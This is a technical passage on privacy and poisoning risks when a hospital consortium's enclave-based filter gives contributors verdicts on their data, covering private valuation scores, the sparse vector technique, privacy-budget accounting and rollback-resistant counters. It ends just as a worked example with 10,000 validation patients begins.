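In their 2026 analysis of private data valuation, Fu and colleagues argue that the conflict between valuation and differential privacy goes beyond KNN-Shapley. A valuation score is meant to measure the effect of one record, and differential privacy limits the effect that one record can have on anything released. The severity of the conflict depends on who receives the score.

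When only a record's owner receives its score, as with a verdict, only the other records need to be hidden. The threshold version gives this kind of guarantee.

If the consortium publishes all the scores, the scores must not reveal the records they describe. But a published score for a single record can't be both private and informative. Suppose a system publishes a list of records it considers mislabelled, and it wrongly lists a certain correctly labelled record 5% of the time. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a δ of zero, it could list the same record at most about 5.5% of the time if the label were wrong. Fu and colleagues don't know of any method that solves this problem efficiently for a whole dataset.

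A hospital that receives private scores could also undo the protection by publishing them. The guarantee covers what other contributors' scores reveal about a patient, but not what that patient's own score reveals. The consortium would need to forbid publication as well as add noise.

### What privacy does to the rankings

Fu and colleagues measured how much one record can affect ordinary Shapley scores. They trained a small neural network on images of digits, estimated the scores, then changed one label and estimated them again. The table compares the largest change in any score with the average size of a score.

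| Method of choosing sets of records | Largest change divided by average score |
|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | Over 100 |
| Random set size, then random set | 4.9 |
| Fixed set size | 1.0 |
| Random orders | 4.6 |
| Random orders, stopping early | 4.7 |

Noise large enough to hide these changes would be at least as large as a typical score. The figures are imperfect evidence about scores that only the owner sees. The largest change may be in the score of the record whose label was changed, which doesn't need to be hidden in that case, and some of the change probably comes from chance differences between the two estimates.

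Averaging a Shapley score over more sets of records doesn't solve the problem. Any other patient belongs to half of all possible sets, so that patient's effect doesn't shrink as the number of sets grows, as it would in an average over a growing number of patients. The system could limit how many sets include each patient, but it would then have fewer sets from which to estimate the scores.

A more promising approach is to make the training private before calculating any scores. TracIn scores a record by adding up, over the course of training, how closely the model changes caused by that record agree with the changes that would improve a prediction for a validation record. If training adds enough noise to make every saved version of the model differentially private, a record's owner can calculate its score from those versions without further reducing other people's privacy. This works only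 if the validation record is public and only the owner receives the score.

Fu and colleagues tested TracIn and a more detailed variant on CIFAR-10. For each test image in a sample, they listed the 100 highest-scoring training images, then compared the lists from models trained with and without noise.

| Epsilon | Overlap with TracIn | Overlap with the variant |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 52% | 39% |
| 7 | 46% | 41% |
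| 4 | 47% | 41% |

About half of the top images changed even at an epsilon of 68, which offers practically no formal protection. Reducing epsilon to 4 made little further difference. Fu and colleagues note that valuation scores vary with the details of training, and they don't report how much the top images overlap between two models trained without noise, so the privacy protection may not have caused all of the change.

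The ability to find wrong labels was much less affected. After the researchers mislabelled 10% of the images, scores from private models were only slightly worse at detecting the wrong labels than scores from ordinary models. Mislabelled records tend to stand out, while the hundredth and two-hundredth most useful images may have almost the same score. A consortium that wants to find bad data therefore has a better chance of combining scores with privacy than one that wants to pay each patient or hospital an exact amount. Wang and colleagues also warn that random noise could make payments unfair.

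### Grouped and bounded scores

Scoring a whole hospital or batch instead of each record can reduce the conflict. Jia and colleagues extended their method to groups of records with a common owner. If 20 hospitals share a total score of 1 for a validation patient, the average is 0.05 per hospital instead of 0.00001 per record, so the same amount of noise distorts the scores much less. One patient is also unlikely to be among the nearest neighbours of many validation patients, so they would usually have little effect on another hospital's total.

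Grouping the scores doesn't remove the worst case, though. In the example with records A and B, X halves the contributor's total whether they receive one score or two. A formal guarantee has to allow for this at every validation patient unless the system limits the effect in some other way. Grouped scores can also reveal facts about a whole hospital, which a guarantee for single patients doesn't hide. A low total also doesn't show the hospital which records to correct, which is the information it wanted most.

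Another option is to cap the scores, which limits how much any one record can change them. Fu and colleagues found that this works badly when scores are very uneven. They studied influence scores, which estimate the effect of removing a record without having to retrain the model. Most of the 100 records they sampled had scores near zero, but a few had scores several orders of magnitude larger. A low cap makes those few records look alike, and a high cap requires noise that hides the differences between the rest. Even with tight caps, the largest change one record could cause was greater than the average score.

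Fu and colleagues prefer a measure whose sensitivity is limited from the start. Of the 11 approaches they compare, they say only the threshold version has a firm limit that holds for any dataset. They attribute this limit partly to its use of a random guess when there are no voters. But the threshold score can change sharply. With two diagnoses, a correctly labelled record that is the only voter scores 0.5, and a second correct voter reduces this to 0.25. The protection comes from adding noise to the counts, and the loss of accuracy is small only when the counts are large.

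The threshold version also measures a record's value to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which may differ from its value to the model the consortium trains. Wang and colleagues defend the nearest-neighbour value as a reasonable approximation, especially if a public model first converts each image or text into a list of numbers that captures its main features. Fu and colleagues doubt that the approximation extends to neural networks in general.

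For rare diseases, where there are few voters, even a well-designed private score would be mostly noise. The consortium could give scores only to records with plenty of voters and ask the hospitals to check the others themselves. It would have to use the noisy counts to decide which records to score, because otherwise a missing score would reveal that the pool contained very few similar patients.

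## The reusable holdout and noisy accept-or-reject tests

A system can add noise to a few counts once and then compute any number of scores from them, as long as the scores need nothing else from the hidden data. But a filter that retrains the model with each new batch and tests it on a validation set must use the hidden records again for every verdict. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to reuse hidden data for repeated tests in *The reusable holdout* (2015), and gave the proofs in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015).

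They had in mind a scientist who splits a dataset in two. The scientist can study the training set freely, but can use the other half, the holdout set, only to check results. Each question asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a model's accuracy. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, reveals a number from the holdout set only when the training set gives a misleading answer:

1. The operator chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B, which is the number of misleading answers the algorithm will correct. The algorithm adds random noise of scale 2σ to T and keeps the result secret.
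2. For each question, the algorithm calculates the average on both sets. It compares the gap between them with the noisy threshold, after adding fresh noise of scale 4σ.
3. If the gap is smaller, the algorithm returns the training average, which the scientist already knew.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average with noise of scale σ. It then draws new noise for the threshold and reduces B by one.
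5. When B reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise follows a Laplace distribution, so it is usually close to zero but occasionally far from it. The distribution's scale is the average size of the noise, ignoring its sign.

Suppose T is 0.04. If a model is 81% accurate on the training set and 79% on the holdout set, the scientist will probably get 81% as the answer. If the figures are 90% and 78%, the answer will be about 78%.

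Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers stay accurate even if the number of questions grows exponentially with n, the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of misleading training results grows more slowly than n². This is consistent with the earlier limit of about n² adaptive questions, because confirming a correct training result reveals very little.

The guarantee needs a lot of data, though. For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof requires about 1.7 million holdout records to allow even one correction. Dwork and colleagues say they didn't intend these settings for direct use.

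### A test on random data

Their main experiment used 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no model could predict new labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated scientist looked for variables that seemed related to the label, kept those with the same relationship in both sets, and predicted each label by a vote of the strongest ones.

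About 500 of the 10,000 variables would pass such a check by chance. With 500 variables, the model scored over 63% on the holdout set, although it was no better than guessing on new data. Each variable had a chance correlation of only about 0.015 with the holdout labels, but combining 500 of them was enough to produce this score.

When the scientist used Thresholdout for the checks, the model no longer overfitted to the holdout set. Its reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 0.04, the threshold in this experiment. In a second experiment, 20 variables did help to predict the label, and the scientist still found a good model. The researchers used less noise than their proof requires and drew it from a bell curve, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover these results. The results still suggest that the method can work with realistic amounts of data.

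### Why one guarantee limits overfitting and disclosure

Thresholdout is differentially private for the holdout records, with an epsilon of at most 2B/(σn), where B is the number of corrections, σ is the noise level and n is the number of records. With ten corrections, a noise level of 0.01 and 10,000 records, epsilon is at most 0.2.

This also limits overfitting. Suppose an attacker uses private verdicts to build a model that scores well on a hidden validation set. If one validation patient changed places with a new patient from the same population, the verdicts would hardly change, so the attacker would probably build much the same model. The model therefore can't be much better at predicting the hidden patient's diagnosis than the new patient's. Applying this to every hidden patient gives

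expected accuracy on hidden patients ≤ e^ε · expected accuracy on new patients.

If the model only guesses on new patients, its expected accuracy on the hidden ones is at most about 55% with an epsilon of 0.1. With an epsilon of 2, the formula gives no useful limit. That epsilon still gives some protection against membership inference, since an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could find at most about 0.74% of the members. Preventing overfitting through privacy alone may therefore require a much smaller epsilon than a consortium would choose to protect patients. In the simplest proof by Dwork and colleagues, epsilon has to be as small as the error that the operator will tolerate.

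A test can also limit overfitting without protecting privacy. Dwork and colleagues describe a second method, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions without noise and stops after a fixed number of failures. Excluding a hospital after its fifth rejection limits overfitting in the same way, but a single verdict can still reveal that a particular patient is in the pool, as in the example with ten patients.

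The usual limit of about n² adaptive questions, where n is the number of hidden records, assumes that the records are independent. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, prove that methods that simply add noise to each answer can fail after about n questions when records are correlated. With 1,000 records, that is about 1,000 questions instead of a million, ignoring constants. Their worst case is a dataset in which a few distinct records each appear many times, much like a thousand readings from 50 patients.

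The other result, from *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026), concerns leaderboards that score several criteria and let users weight them as they like. The Ladder protects a leaderboard with one ranking because few submissions set a new record. With many rankings, far more submissions can set a record on at least one, and each of those submissions brings new feedback. Allouah and Duchi prove that the amount of hidden data needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, up to the amount needed for general adaptive questions.

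They also attacked four collections of language-model tests by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models. In some attacks, the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record. In others, the attacker saw a submission's separate task scores if no earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. The attacks with separate scores produced a false winner in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% for the overall score. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, far more than the number of batches a hospital would send. Still, a filter that reported separate results for every diagnosis would leak more than one that gave a single verdict.

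### Adding up the cost of verdicts

A privacy guarantee for one verdict says little about a hospital that receives hundreds. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, give two rules for the total. Under the basic rule, the epsilons simply add up, so k verdicts with an epsilon of ε each cost kε. The advanced rule allows a small failure probability δ, and gives

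√(2k ln(1/δ)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term grows only with the square root of k because some verdicts make a patient's presence look slightly more likely and others slightly less, so they partly cancel out. The table shows the totals when each verdict has an epsilon of 0.1 and δ is 0.000001.

| Verdicts | Basic rule | Advanced rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 120 | 12 | 7.0 |
| 500 | 50 | 17 |

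Both rules are valid, so the consortium can use whichever gives the lower total, which is the advanced rule from about 35 verdicts on. For 500 verdicts it reduces the total from 50 to 17, but an epsilon of 17 still allows one patient's record to change a probability by a factor of about 24 million. The row for 120 verdicts covers 20 hospitals that each send six monthly batches. The consortium has to count all 120 verdicts together because hospitals can share what they learn.

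### Paying only for rejections

Thresholdout relies on an older method, the sparse vector technique, which can give any number of answers on one side of a threshold for a fixed privacy loss. This suits a filter that accepts most batches.

Suppose the consortium has 10,000 validation patients. The filter retrains the model with each new batch, counts how many of these patients the model misdiagnoses, and rejects the batch if there are 1,000 errors or more. One validation patient can change this count by at most one. The version by Lyu and colleagues would work as follows for a total privacy budget of ε:

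1. The consortium chooses c, the maximum number of rejections.
2. The filter adds noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold and keeps this noisy threshold secret.
3. For each batch, it adds fresh noise of scale 4c/ε to the number of errors.
4. It rejects the batch if the noisy count reaches the noisy threshold, and otherwise accepts it.
5. After c rejections, it stops giving verdicts.

With an epsilon of 1 and ten rejections, the noise in the count averages 40 patients, or 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The filter would almost always reject a batch that led to 1,200 errors, but it would also reject about 30% of batches that led to 980 errors.

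Acceptances reveal little about any one patient because the noise in the secret threshold hides the patient's effect on all of them at once. Suppose that one patient's record raises every count by one, making each batch slightly less likely to pass. If the threshold were also one higher, every batch would be as likely to pass as before, and the noise makes that higher threshold almost as probable as the original one. Raising the threshold makes rejections less likely, so the noise in each rejected batch's own count must hide the patient's effect on that rejection.

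The same argument works if the filter counts acceptances against its budget instead of rejections, as *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) points out for a related version. But the consortium has to choose in advance which verdict to count.

*Unleash the Power of Ellipsis* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard accuracy bound, which implies that accepting more batches makes the filter only slightly less accurate. Suppose that epsilon is 1 and only the last batch should be rejected. With 95% probability, the filter correctly classifies every batch that is more than about 68 patients from the cut-off if there are 120 batches, or more than about 140 patients from it if there are a million.

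The saving disappears if rejections are common. With a total epsilon of 2 and noise with an average size of ten patients, ordinary noisy verdicts would use up the privacy budget after 20 batches. The sparse vector technique would allow any number of acceptances on the same budget, but only five rejections.

Researchers have since reduced the noise. Lyu and colleagues found that it helps to use most of the privacy budget on the counts rather than the threshold, which would reduce the combined noise by about 40% in the example with ten rejections. Liu and colleagues use a different noise distribution, since a yes-or-no answer reveals less than the noisy count behind it. They report improvements of 2% to 50% on their accuracy measures.

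These methods still use up some of the privacy budget for every answer on the chosen side of the threshold. *Differentially private testing for relevant dependencies in high dimensions* (2025) calculates that one version of the technique, set to add very little noise, guarantees only an epsilon of about 450.

The guarantee in the hospital example covers only the validation patients. The model was trained on the pooled records, and a single one of those records could change the number of errors by much more than one.

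### Forcing the filter to reject

A hostile hospital could send ten batches with random labels and use up all ten rejections. The filter would then have to stop giving verdicts to anyone. Allowing 100 rejections from the start would make this harder, but the noise would average 400 patients, or four percentage points, and the filter would miss a lot of poison. Counting acceptances against the limit wouldn't help either, because the hospital could use those up with ordinary data.

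When the budget runs out, the enclave could continue to filter without telling hospitals the results. The hostile hospital would then have stopped only the feedback, but honest hospitals would lose the warnings they need to correct their mistakes.

The consortium could give each hospital its own quota of rejections. One rejection per hospital would allow 20 in total, and the noise would average 80 patients. A hospital that had used its quota would receive no more verdicts, but the others could continue.

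A similar problem arises in web browsers. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a proposed web standard that lets advertisers measure whether their ads lead to purchases. Each browser keeps a privacy budget for its user. If all advertisers share one budget, an attacker can exhaust it by registering many websites. Big Bird prevents this with per-website quotas and a limit on how many websites can use the budget after a single user action. The draft standard has adopted this algorithm.

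Tholoniat and colleagues also prove that separate budgets don't stop an advertiser from learning more about a person than its own budget allows, even if nobody colludes. This happens because one advertiser's results can influence which ads people see, and so affect the data that another advertiser later measures. Hospitals could affect one another in the same way if they changed their submissions after a rejection and the accepted data then influenced the filter. A consortium that uses quotas therefore still needs to calculate the total epsilon for all hospitals together.

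A more precise method deducts from each person's budget only for answers that depend on that person's data. The proposed web standard already does this, and *PREM* (2025) applies the idea to repeated threshold tests. This method could make some attacks on the budget much less effective. Suppose a filter counts how many pooled patients have a higher platelet count than the one submitted. If a hospital submits an impossible value of ten million, no patient contributes to the count, so the rejection needn't use up anyone's budget. The consortium would have to keep each patient's remaining budget secret, because it depends on the patient's records.

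### Published versions that weren't private

The sparse vector technique is easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues compared six versions, including their own, and found that only two provided the intended privacy. A third provided a much weaker guarantee. With a limit of 50 positive answers, its real epsilon could be about 38 times the intended value, even in the favourable case its designers used it for. The other three provided no guarantee for any finite epsilon.

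One version added noise to the threshold but not to the measurements. Suppose the threshold is 0, and two measurements are 0 and 1 without a patient's record but 1 and 0 with it. Without the record, the answers are "below" and then "above" if the noisy threshold falls between 0 and 1. With the record, that sequence is impossible, so seeing it proves that the record is absent.

Another version released the noisy measurement whenever it exceeded the secret threshold. This revealed that the threshold was lower than the released number, so later negative answers also added to the privacy loss. A consortium could easily make this mistake by telling a hospital its score along with the rejection. Thresholdout avoids this by drawing separate noise for the number it returns.

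Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), who first exposed the problem, argued in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* that three of the published versions had no finite epsilon. Lyu and colleagues agree about two, but show that the third, whose epsilon could be about 38 times too high, does have a finite epsilon. They also found an error in Chen and Machanavajjhala's proof. By the same reasoning, a correct version would have failed too.

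Hospitals that review a filter's code could easily miss such errors, but automated checks may help. A tool described in *Testing Differential Privacy with Dual Interpreters* (2020) accepted the two correct versions and rejected the other four. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) provides a computer-checked proof for a version in which questions don't depend on earlier answers, so the proof wouldn't cover hospitals that revise their batches after each verdict.

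### The rule remains visible

Even a correct private filter doesn't hide its cut-off from a poisoner. Suppose the filter accepts a platelet count only if at least 1,000 of the 100,000 pooled patients have a higher one. If the counts follow the same bell curve as before, the cut-off is about 388,000. One patient's data can change the number of higher counts by at most one, so the consortium can use the sparse vector technique.

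With an epsilon of 1 and a limit of ten rejections, the noise again averages 40 patients. The pooled platelet counts near the cut-off are about 22 apart, so this noise typically shifts the cut-off by only about 900. A hospital that halves the search range with each verdict would need about ten verdicts, five of them rejections, to find the cut-off to within roughly 2,000. It could then send counts of 385,000, and nearly all of them would pass.

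This doesn't break the privacy guarantee. The cut-off would be almost the same without any particular patient, so learning it reveals almost nothing about whether that patient is in the pool. A larger pool makes the rule even easier to learn. With a million patients and a cut-off at the same percentile, the same noise would shift it by only about 90.

General facts about a population can still harm individuals. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) shows that an attacker can use differentially private statistics to guess a person's attributes with some accuracy. The statistics reveal population patterns that the attacker can apply to anyone, including people whose records were never in the dataset.

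*QuanText* (2026) likewise notes that differential privacy gives only weak protection to facts about a whole dataset, such as the share of records with some attribute. Other methods can protect them. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) tested an attacker who had to tell whether a property related to income was 0.45 or 0.55. The attacker was right 75% of the time without a defence and close to 50% with strong noise.

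The consortium can't hide a filter's rule this way and keep the filter accurate. If the filter reliably accepts counts of 380,000 and rejects counts of 396,000, anyone who receives those verdicts knows the cut-off lies between the two counts. The consortium therefore has to assume that a poisoner will learn the rule, and limit the effect of data that the filter accepts. A hospital that supplied 5% of the pool and sent only counts of 385,000 could raise the average by about 6,750, however private the verdicts were.

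## Keeping count of submissions inside an enclave

Privacy budgets and rejection quotas work only if the filter has a reliable record of the verdicts it has already given. The enclave keeps this record in protected memory while the filter runs. That memory is lost when the computer restarts, so the enclave also seals the record (encrypts and signs it) and saves it to a disk that the operator controls. The operator can't read or alter the sealed record, but can keep an old copy and give it back to the enclave later.

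Suppose each hospital may receive six verdicts, and one hospital has used all six. If the operator restarts the enclave with a file saved after the first verdict, the file's signature is still valid, and the hospital can receive five more. Security researchers call this a rollback. Starting two enclaves from the same file, known as forking, has a similar effect because each enclave counts only its own verdicts. Remote attestation doesn't detect either problem, since every enclave is genuine and runs the approved program.

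The damage is greater if the filter relies on noise, because each extra answer to the same question brings fresh noise, which the hospital can average away. If total epsilon is limited to 2, ten rollbacks to the starting file would let the real total reach 22.

Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Do Not Forget*, examined nine earlier systems for differential privacy. Two kept no overall budget, six kept one only in memory, and one saved it to disk without protection against rollback. A system that keeps its budget only in memory loses the record of how much is left when it crashes. The enclave could refuse to give verdicts after a restart, but then a single power cut would end the feedback for all 20 hospitals.

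A cloud company has little use for extra verdicts if the enclave encrypts them for the hospital. But the company might collude with a hospital, which Jin and colleagues allow for. If one of the 20 hospitals hosts the computer, that hospital is both operator and contributor.

### Counters that the operator can't turn back

Early Intel enclaves could use a hardware counter that only went up. The enclave raised the counter whenever it saved a file and wrote the new number into the file. After a restart, it compared the file's number with the counter and refused the file if it was out of date. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) reports that raising the counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds and that its memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes, which is two years at one write a minute. That many writes would be enough for a consortium that gives 100,000 verdicts, but some changes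 to the computer deleted the counters.

ROTE keeps the counters in enclaves on other computers instead. Before an enclave treats a save as complete, it sends the new number to the others and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it requests the latest number from them and checks that its file matches.

The enclave shouldn't have to wait for every computer, since some may be switched off, and an attacker may have broken into others. If u computers may be unreachable and f may be compromised, ROTE needs

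n = f + 2u + 1

computers to hold the counter. Suppose each of the 20 hospitals runs one. The system can then tolerate seven unreachable computers and five compromised ones. The enclave waits for 13 confirmations when it saves and consults 13 computers after a restart. Any two groups of 13 out of 20 have at least six members in common. At most five of those are compromised, so at least one honest computer reports the latest number.

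According to Matetic and colleagues, the only way to defeat ROTE is to reset the whole group to its starting state, as long as no more computers fail than the formula allows. A cloud company that ran all 20 computers could do that. If each hospital ran its own computer, the company would need every hospital to cooperate.

Nimble, a system from 2023, also uses a group of enclaves to record the latest state. Jin and colleagues describe a simplified version of such a service, which stores the current state with a number and accepts a new state only if its number is exactly one higher. Suppose two copies of the filter have both reached number 40 and try to record verdict 41. The service accepts one copy's request and refuses the other's, and the refused copy must not send its verdict. The service also signs each reply along with a random number the filter has just sent, so an operator can't pass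 off an old reply as a new one. Jin and colleagues note that systems of this kind assume that most of the computers are running and honest.

The delays are small for a consortium. In tests by Matetic and colleagues, an update took one to two milliseconds when the computers were on a local network and apparently hundreds of milliseconds when they were far apart. Jin and colleagues built a complete system, ElephantDP, using a similar network called Narrator. Queries took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as in an unprotected version, with a smaller relative slowdown for complex queries. Such delays would hardly slow a filter that retrains a model before each verdict.

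Other designs make different compromises:

- Fernandez, Brito and colleagues (2023), in *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality*, use leases to limit how many copies of an enclave may run, alongside a separate check for rollback.
- Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Rollbaccine*, protect the whole disk automatically, so that programmers don't have to change their software. The overhead was about 19% in most tests.
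- *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) lets the users of an enclave detect tampering together. The hospitals could do this by comparing numbered receipts for their verdicts. But they would discover the problem only after the extra verdicts had gone out.

Sometimes the operator has a good reason to restore an old copy, such as a faulty update that corrupted the data. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, point out that earlier defences treat every rollback as an attack and so prevent legitimate repairs. Their system, Rebound, allows a restoration if a policy authorises it. A consortium could adopt a policy that restores the training records but never the count of verdicts, because a hospital still knows the verdicts it has already received.

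### Recording a verdict before sending it

Even a reliable counter can fail to limit submissions if the filter sends each verdict before recording it. If the enclave crashes between the two steps, the hospital has its verdict but the budget is unchanged. An operator who can stop the enclave at will could make this happen repeatedly.

Recording the submission first fixes this, but if the enclave crashes before sending the verdict, the submission still counts against the hospital, which never received an answer. The filter could calculate the verdict again, but it would add different noise. Someone who had intercepted the first answer would then have two, though the enclave had counted only one submission.

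ElephantDP therefore saves the new budget and the answer together before it sends anything. After a crash, it sends the saved answer again. Jin and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls the storage and the network, and can restart the enclaves, learns no more than they would from a trusted person answering the same queries within the budget. The proof assumes that the enclaves are secure. It also covers only a dataset that never changes, while the consortium's pool grows every month.

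### Google's ledger

Google has built a system that ties a budget to the data itself. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, designed it for statistics and models based on data from people's phones. Its main part is the ledger, a program in an enclave that holds the keys to the uploaded data. The process has four steps:

1. The phone checks the ledger's attestation and a policy that lists which programs may process the data, in what order and how many times.
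2. The phone encrypts its data with the ledger's public key, attaches the policy so that nobody can change it later, and uploads the result to ordinary storage.
3. A program in another enclave asks the ledger for the key to the data. The ledger checks the program's attestation and the number of uses left, records the new use and releases the key.
4. The last program in the sequence publishes a result, usually a total with noise added. Any earlier results stay encrypted under the same policy.

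In one example, the first program selects the relevant data and the second adds it up, with an ε of at most 1 and a δ of at most 10⁻¹⁵. Each program may use the data once.

The ledger keeps its record of uses in the same memory as the decryption key. An operator who restarts the ledger to erase the record also erases the key, and then nobody can read the data. The keys expire after a set time, and the ledger can then delete their records of use. Enclaves have no reliable clock, so the policies also limit the number of uses.

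With a single ledger, an ordinary crash would also destroy access to all the data. Google therefore runs several copies, which agree on every change using a strengthened version of Raft, a standard method for keeping records consistent across computers. Using several copies brings back the risk of rollback and forking, so together they have to guard against both, as ROTE and Nimble do.

Google has used the design. Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, announced its use for statistics from phones, and Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, described applying it to on-device generative AI features. The first version, by Eichner and colleagues, did not address physical attacks or leaks through timing or memory access. In May 2026, Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*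 added a layer of cryptography that combines the data before any enclave can read it. Confidentiality therefore no longer depends entirely on the hardware, although the limit on uses presumably still depends on the ledger.

Eichner and colleagues suggest that organisations could also train models together by processing their data centrally in enclaves. In the hospital consortium, each validation record could carry a policy that allows the filter to use it for 120 verdicts, after which the ledger would withhold the key.

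If the filter fetched the validation records once and kept them in memory, it could give thousands of verdicts while the ledger recorded a single use. To prevent this, the filter would have to delete the records after each verdict and request the key again, or the approved program would have to enforce its own limit. The hospitals would also need to agree on the policy before uploading anything, because nobody can loosen it afterwards.

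### Stored answers and repeatable noise

A hospital may innocently send the same batch twice, for example if its connection failed before the verdict arrived. The filter can store a fingerprint of each batch with its verdict, and return the stored verdict when an identical batch arrives. This uses none of the privacy budget because the hospital learns nothing new. It also prevents the hospital from averaging away the noise by resending the batch. The store needs the same protection as the count, since a rollback would delete recent verdicts.

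The filter can also calculate the noise instead of drawing it at random. It feeds a secret key and the batch's fingerprint into a function whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The same batch then always gets the same noise, even after a rollback or in a second copy of the filter with the same key. The filter still needs the count, because after a rollback it would answer new questions that the hospital had no budget left to ask. The key must also stay secret, because anyone who had it could subtract the noise.

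Repeatable noise is dangerous if the hidden data changes between two identical questions. Suppose a model misdiagnoses 980 validation patients, and the filter adds 12 and reports 992. Mrs Jones's record then joins the validation set, the model misdiagnoses her too, and the filter adds the same 12 and reports 993. Subtracting one report from the other cancels the noise and reveals her presence. Eichner and colleagues argue that, for this reason, repeating the noise is not a sufficient defence against an operator who chooses whose data to include. The filter should therefore also feed the version number of the reference data into the function that generates the noise. Each update then produces new noise, and the filter has to count the new answer against the budget. Stored verdicts need a version number for the same reason.

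Neither method stops a hospital from making a tiny change. A platelet count of 370,001 has a different fingerprint from 370,000, so the filter finds no stored answer and calculates new noise. The hospital can repeat this to average the noise away, as it could with the randomised cut-off.

The filter could round each count to the nearest 10,000 before judging it or calculating the noise. Between zero and 1,000,000, this would leave only 101 different questions about one variable. But the filter would treat an honest count of 374,000 as 370,000. Rounding also helps much less when a verdict depends on many variables. In a batch of several hundred records, the hospital could change one value just enough that it rounds differently, which would produce new noise while hardly affecting the trained model.

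A monitor for similar submissions might catch crude attempts, but the filter can't reliably distinguish them from honest corrections. It therefore has to count every batch that isn't an exact repeat against the sender's budget. An exact repeat should go uncounted only when it comes from the hospital that sent the original. Otherwise, a hospital could send a batch for the first time, see that its budget hadn't changed, and learn that another hospital had already sent the same records.

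### Who counts as one contributor

To limit each contributor's submissions, the enclave must know who sent each batch. Google's system partly avoids this requirement because each phone keeps a log of its own contributions, which Google's software on the phone uses to avoid contributing too often. In the consortium, a hostile hospital could alter its own software, so the enclave has to do the counting.

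The hospitals could first check one another's legal registration and ownership. Each would then create a signing key, and the filter would accept only batches signed with a key on the agreed list. Attestation should cover this list, because otherwise the operator could add invented hospitals, each with its own budget of verdicts. A company that owns several hospitals should share one budget among them, because extra accounts weaken a limit, as they do on a leaderboard. An intruder who stole a key could still use up a hospital's budget and learn from the verdicts.

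Identity checks matter less for the total privacy budget. Eichner and colleagues designed their system so that a person's guarantee holds even if every other participant is fake or controlled by an attacker. A single total epsilon for all 20 hospitals likewise gives the consortium a guarantee that holds however many of them collude.

A submission budget has no such protection, because the enclave can't stop hospitals from talking to one another. In the platelet search, the upper cut-off initially lay in a range of 760,000. A hospital with six verdicts could narrow this to about 11,900. Two hospitals that took turns would have 12 verdicts and could narrow it to about 190. To limit even three colluding hospitals to six verdicts in total, the consortium could give each hospital only two.

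## Submission limits, coarse verdicts and private scores compared in one consortium

A consortium can cap the number of verdicts each hospital receives if it protects its count from rollback, for instance with an append-only ledger like the one in *DIST-FL* (2026). The cap's effect depends on how many verdicts an attack needs, which varies enormously from case to case.

| Case | Who sees the answer | Hidden data behind it | Answers used | Harm | Defence tested |
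|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filters | The sender | The filter's weights | Typically 9,000 to 261,000 | Bad messages pass | None |
| Competition leaderboards | Every team | Test labels | 1,000 | Inflated scores | Reporting only clear improvements |
| Self-updating detectors | The attacker | Accepted records | None, because the attacker knew the mean | Poison passes | Cap on rejected honest data |
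| Federated learning | Every participant | Other participants' updates | About 100 models | Exposes whose data is poor | Secure aggregation, which didn't prevent it |
| Duplicate detection | The submitter | Other users' records | One per record | Membership inference | None for verdicts |
| Data selection | Anyone who sees the selection | Private reference records | 12.8 million, or one per planted image | Membership inference | Added noise |
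| Quality scores | The record's owner | The pool and the validation set | One | Membership inference, though weak | Noisy counts |
| Reusable holdout | The analyst | Holdout records | Up to 10,000 | Inflated scores | Noisy threshold |
| Restarted enclaves | A contributor helped by the operator | The filter's reference data | No limit | Cancels any cap on verdicts | Counters on other computers |

A cap on submissions works best against searches. A hospital that looks for a cut-off by repeatedly halving the range needs about ten verdicts and would learn little from two. A cap does much less against membership inference, where one verdict can be enough. A hospital that may submit only once can still send a copy of one patient's scan and see whether the filter flags it as a duplicate.

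Coarse verdicts can still expose private data. Using only yes-or-no results, Wahdany and colleagues could identify every private record that influenced a selection. Noise protects individual records, but a filter accurate enough to be useful still shows a poisoner roughly where its cut-off lies. An attacker who already knows a self-updating detector's mean doesn't need verdicts, so the consortium has to limit that attacker's share of the data instead.

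No published study appears to have directly measured either harm in an enclave that sends contributors verdicts on their training data. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) states that enclaves can check whether datasets are trustworthy and useful without violating confidentiality. That is true of the checking, but a verdict that leaves the enclave is a separate output. *PrivaDE* (Wong, Ciampi and Torkamani, 2025) uses cryptography to let a model owner and a dataset owner calculate how useful the data would be without fully exposing the model or the data to each other, but the score still depends on both the model and the data. For the hospitals, the best available figures come from general theory.

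### Figures for 10,000 validation patients

Suppose the 20 hospitals set aside 10,000 patients' records for validation, and the filter accepts or rejects each batch based on the model's accuracy on those records. The filter gives 20 verdicts in total if each hospital gets one, 120 if each gets one a month for six months, and 500 if each gets 25.

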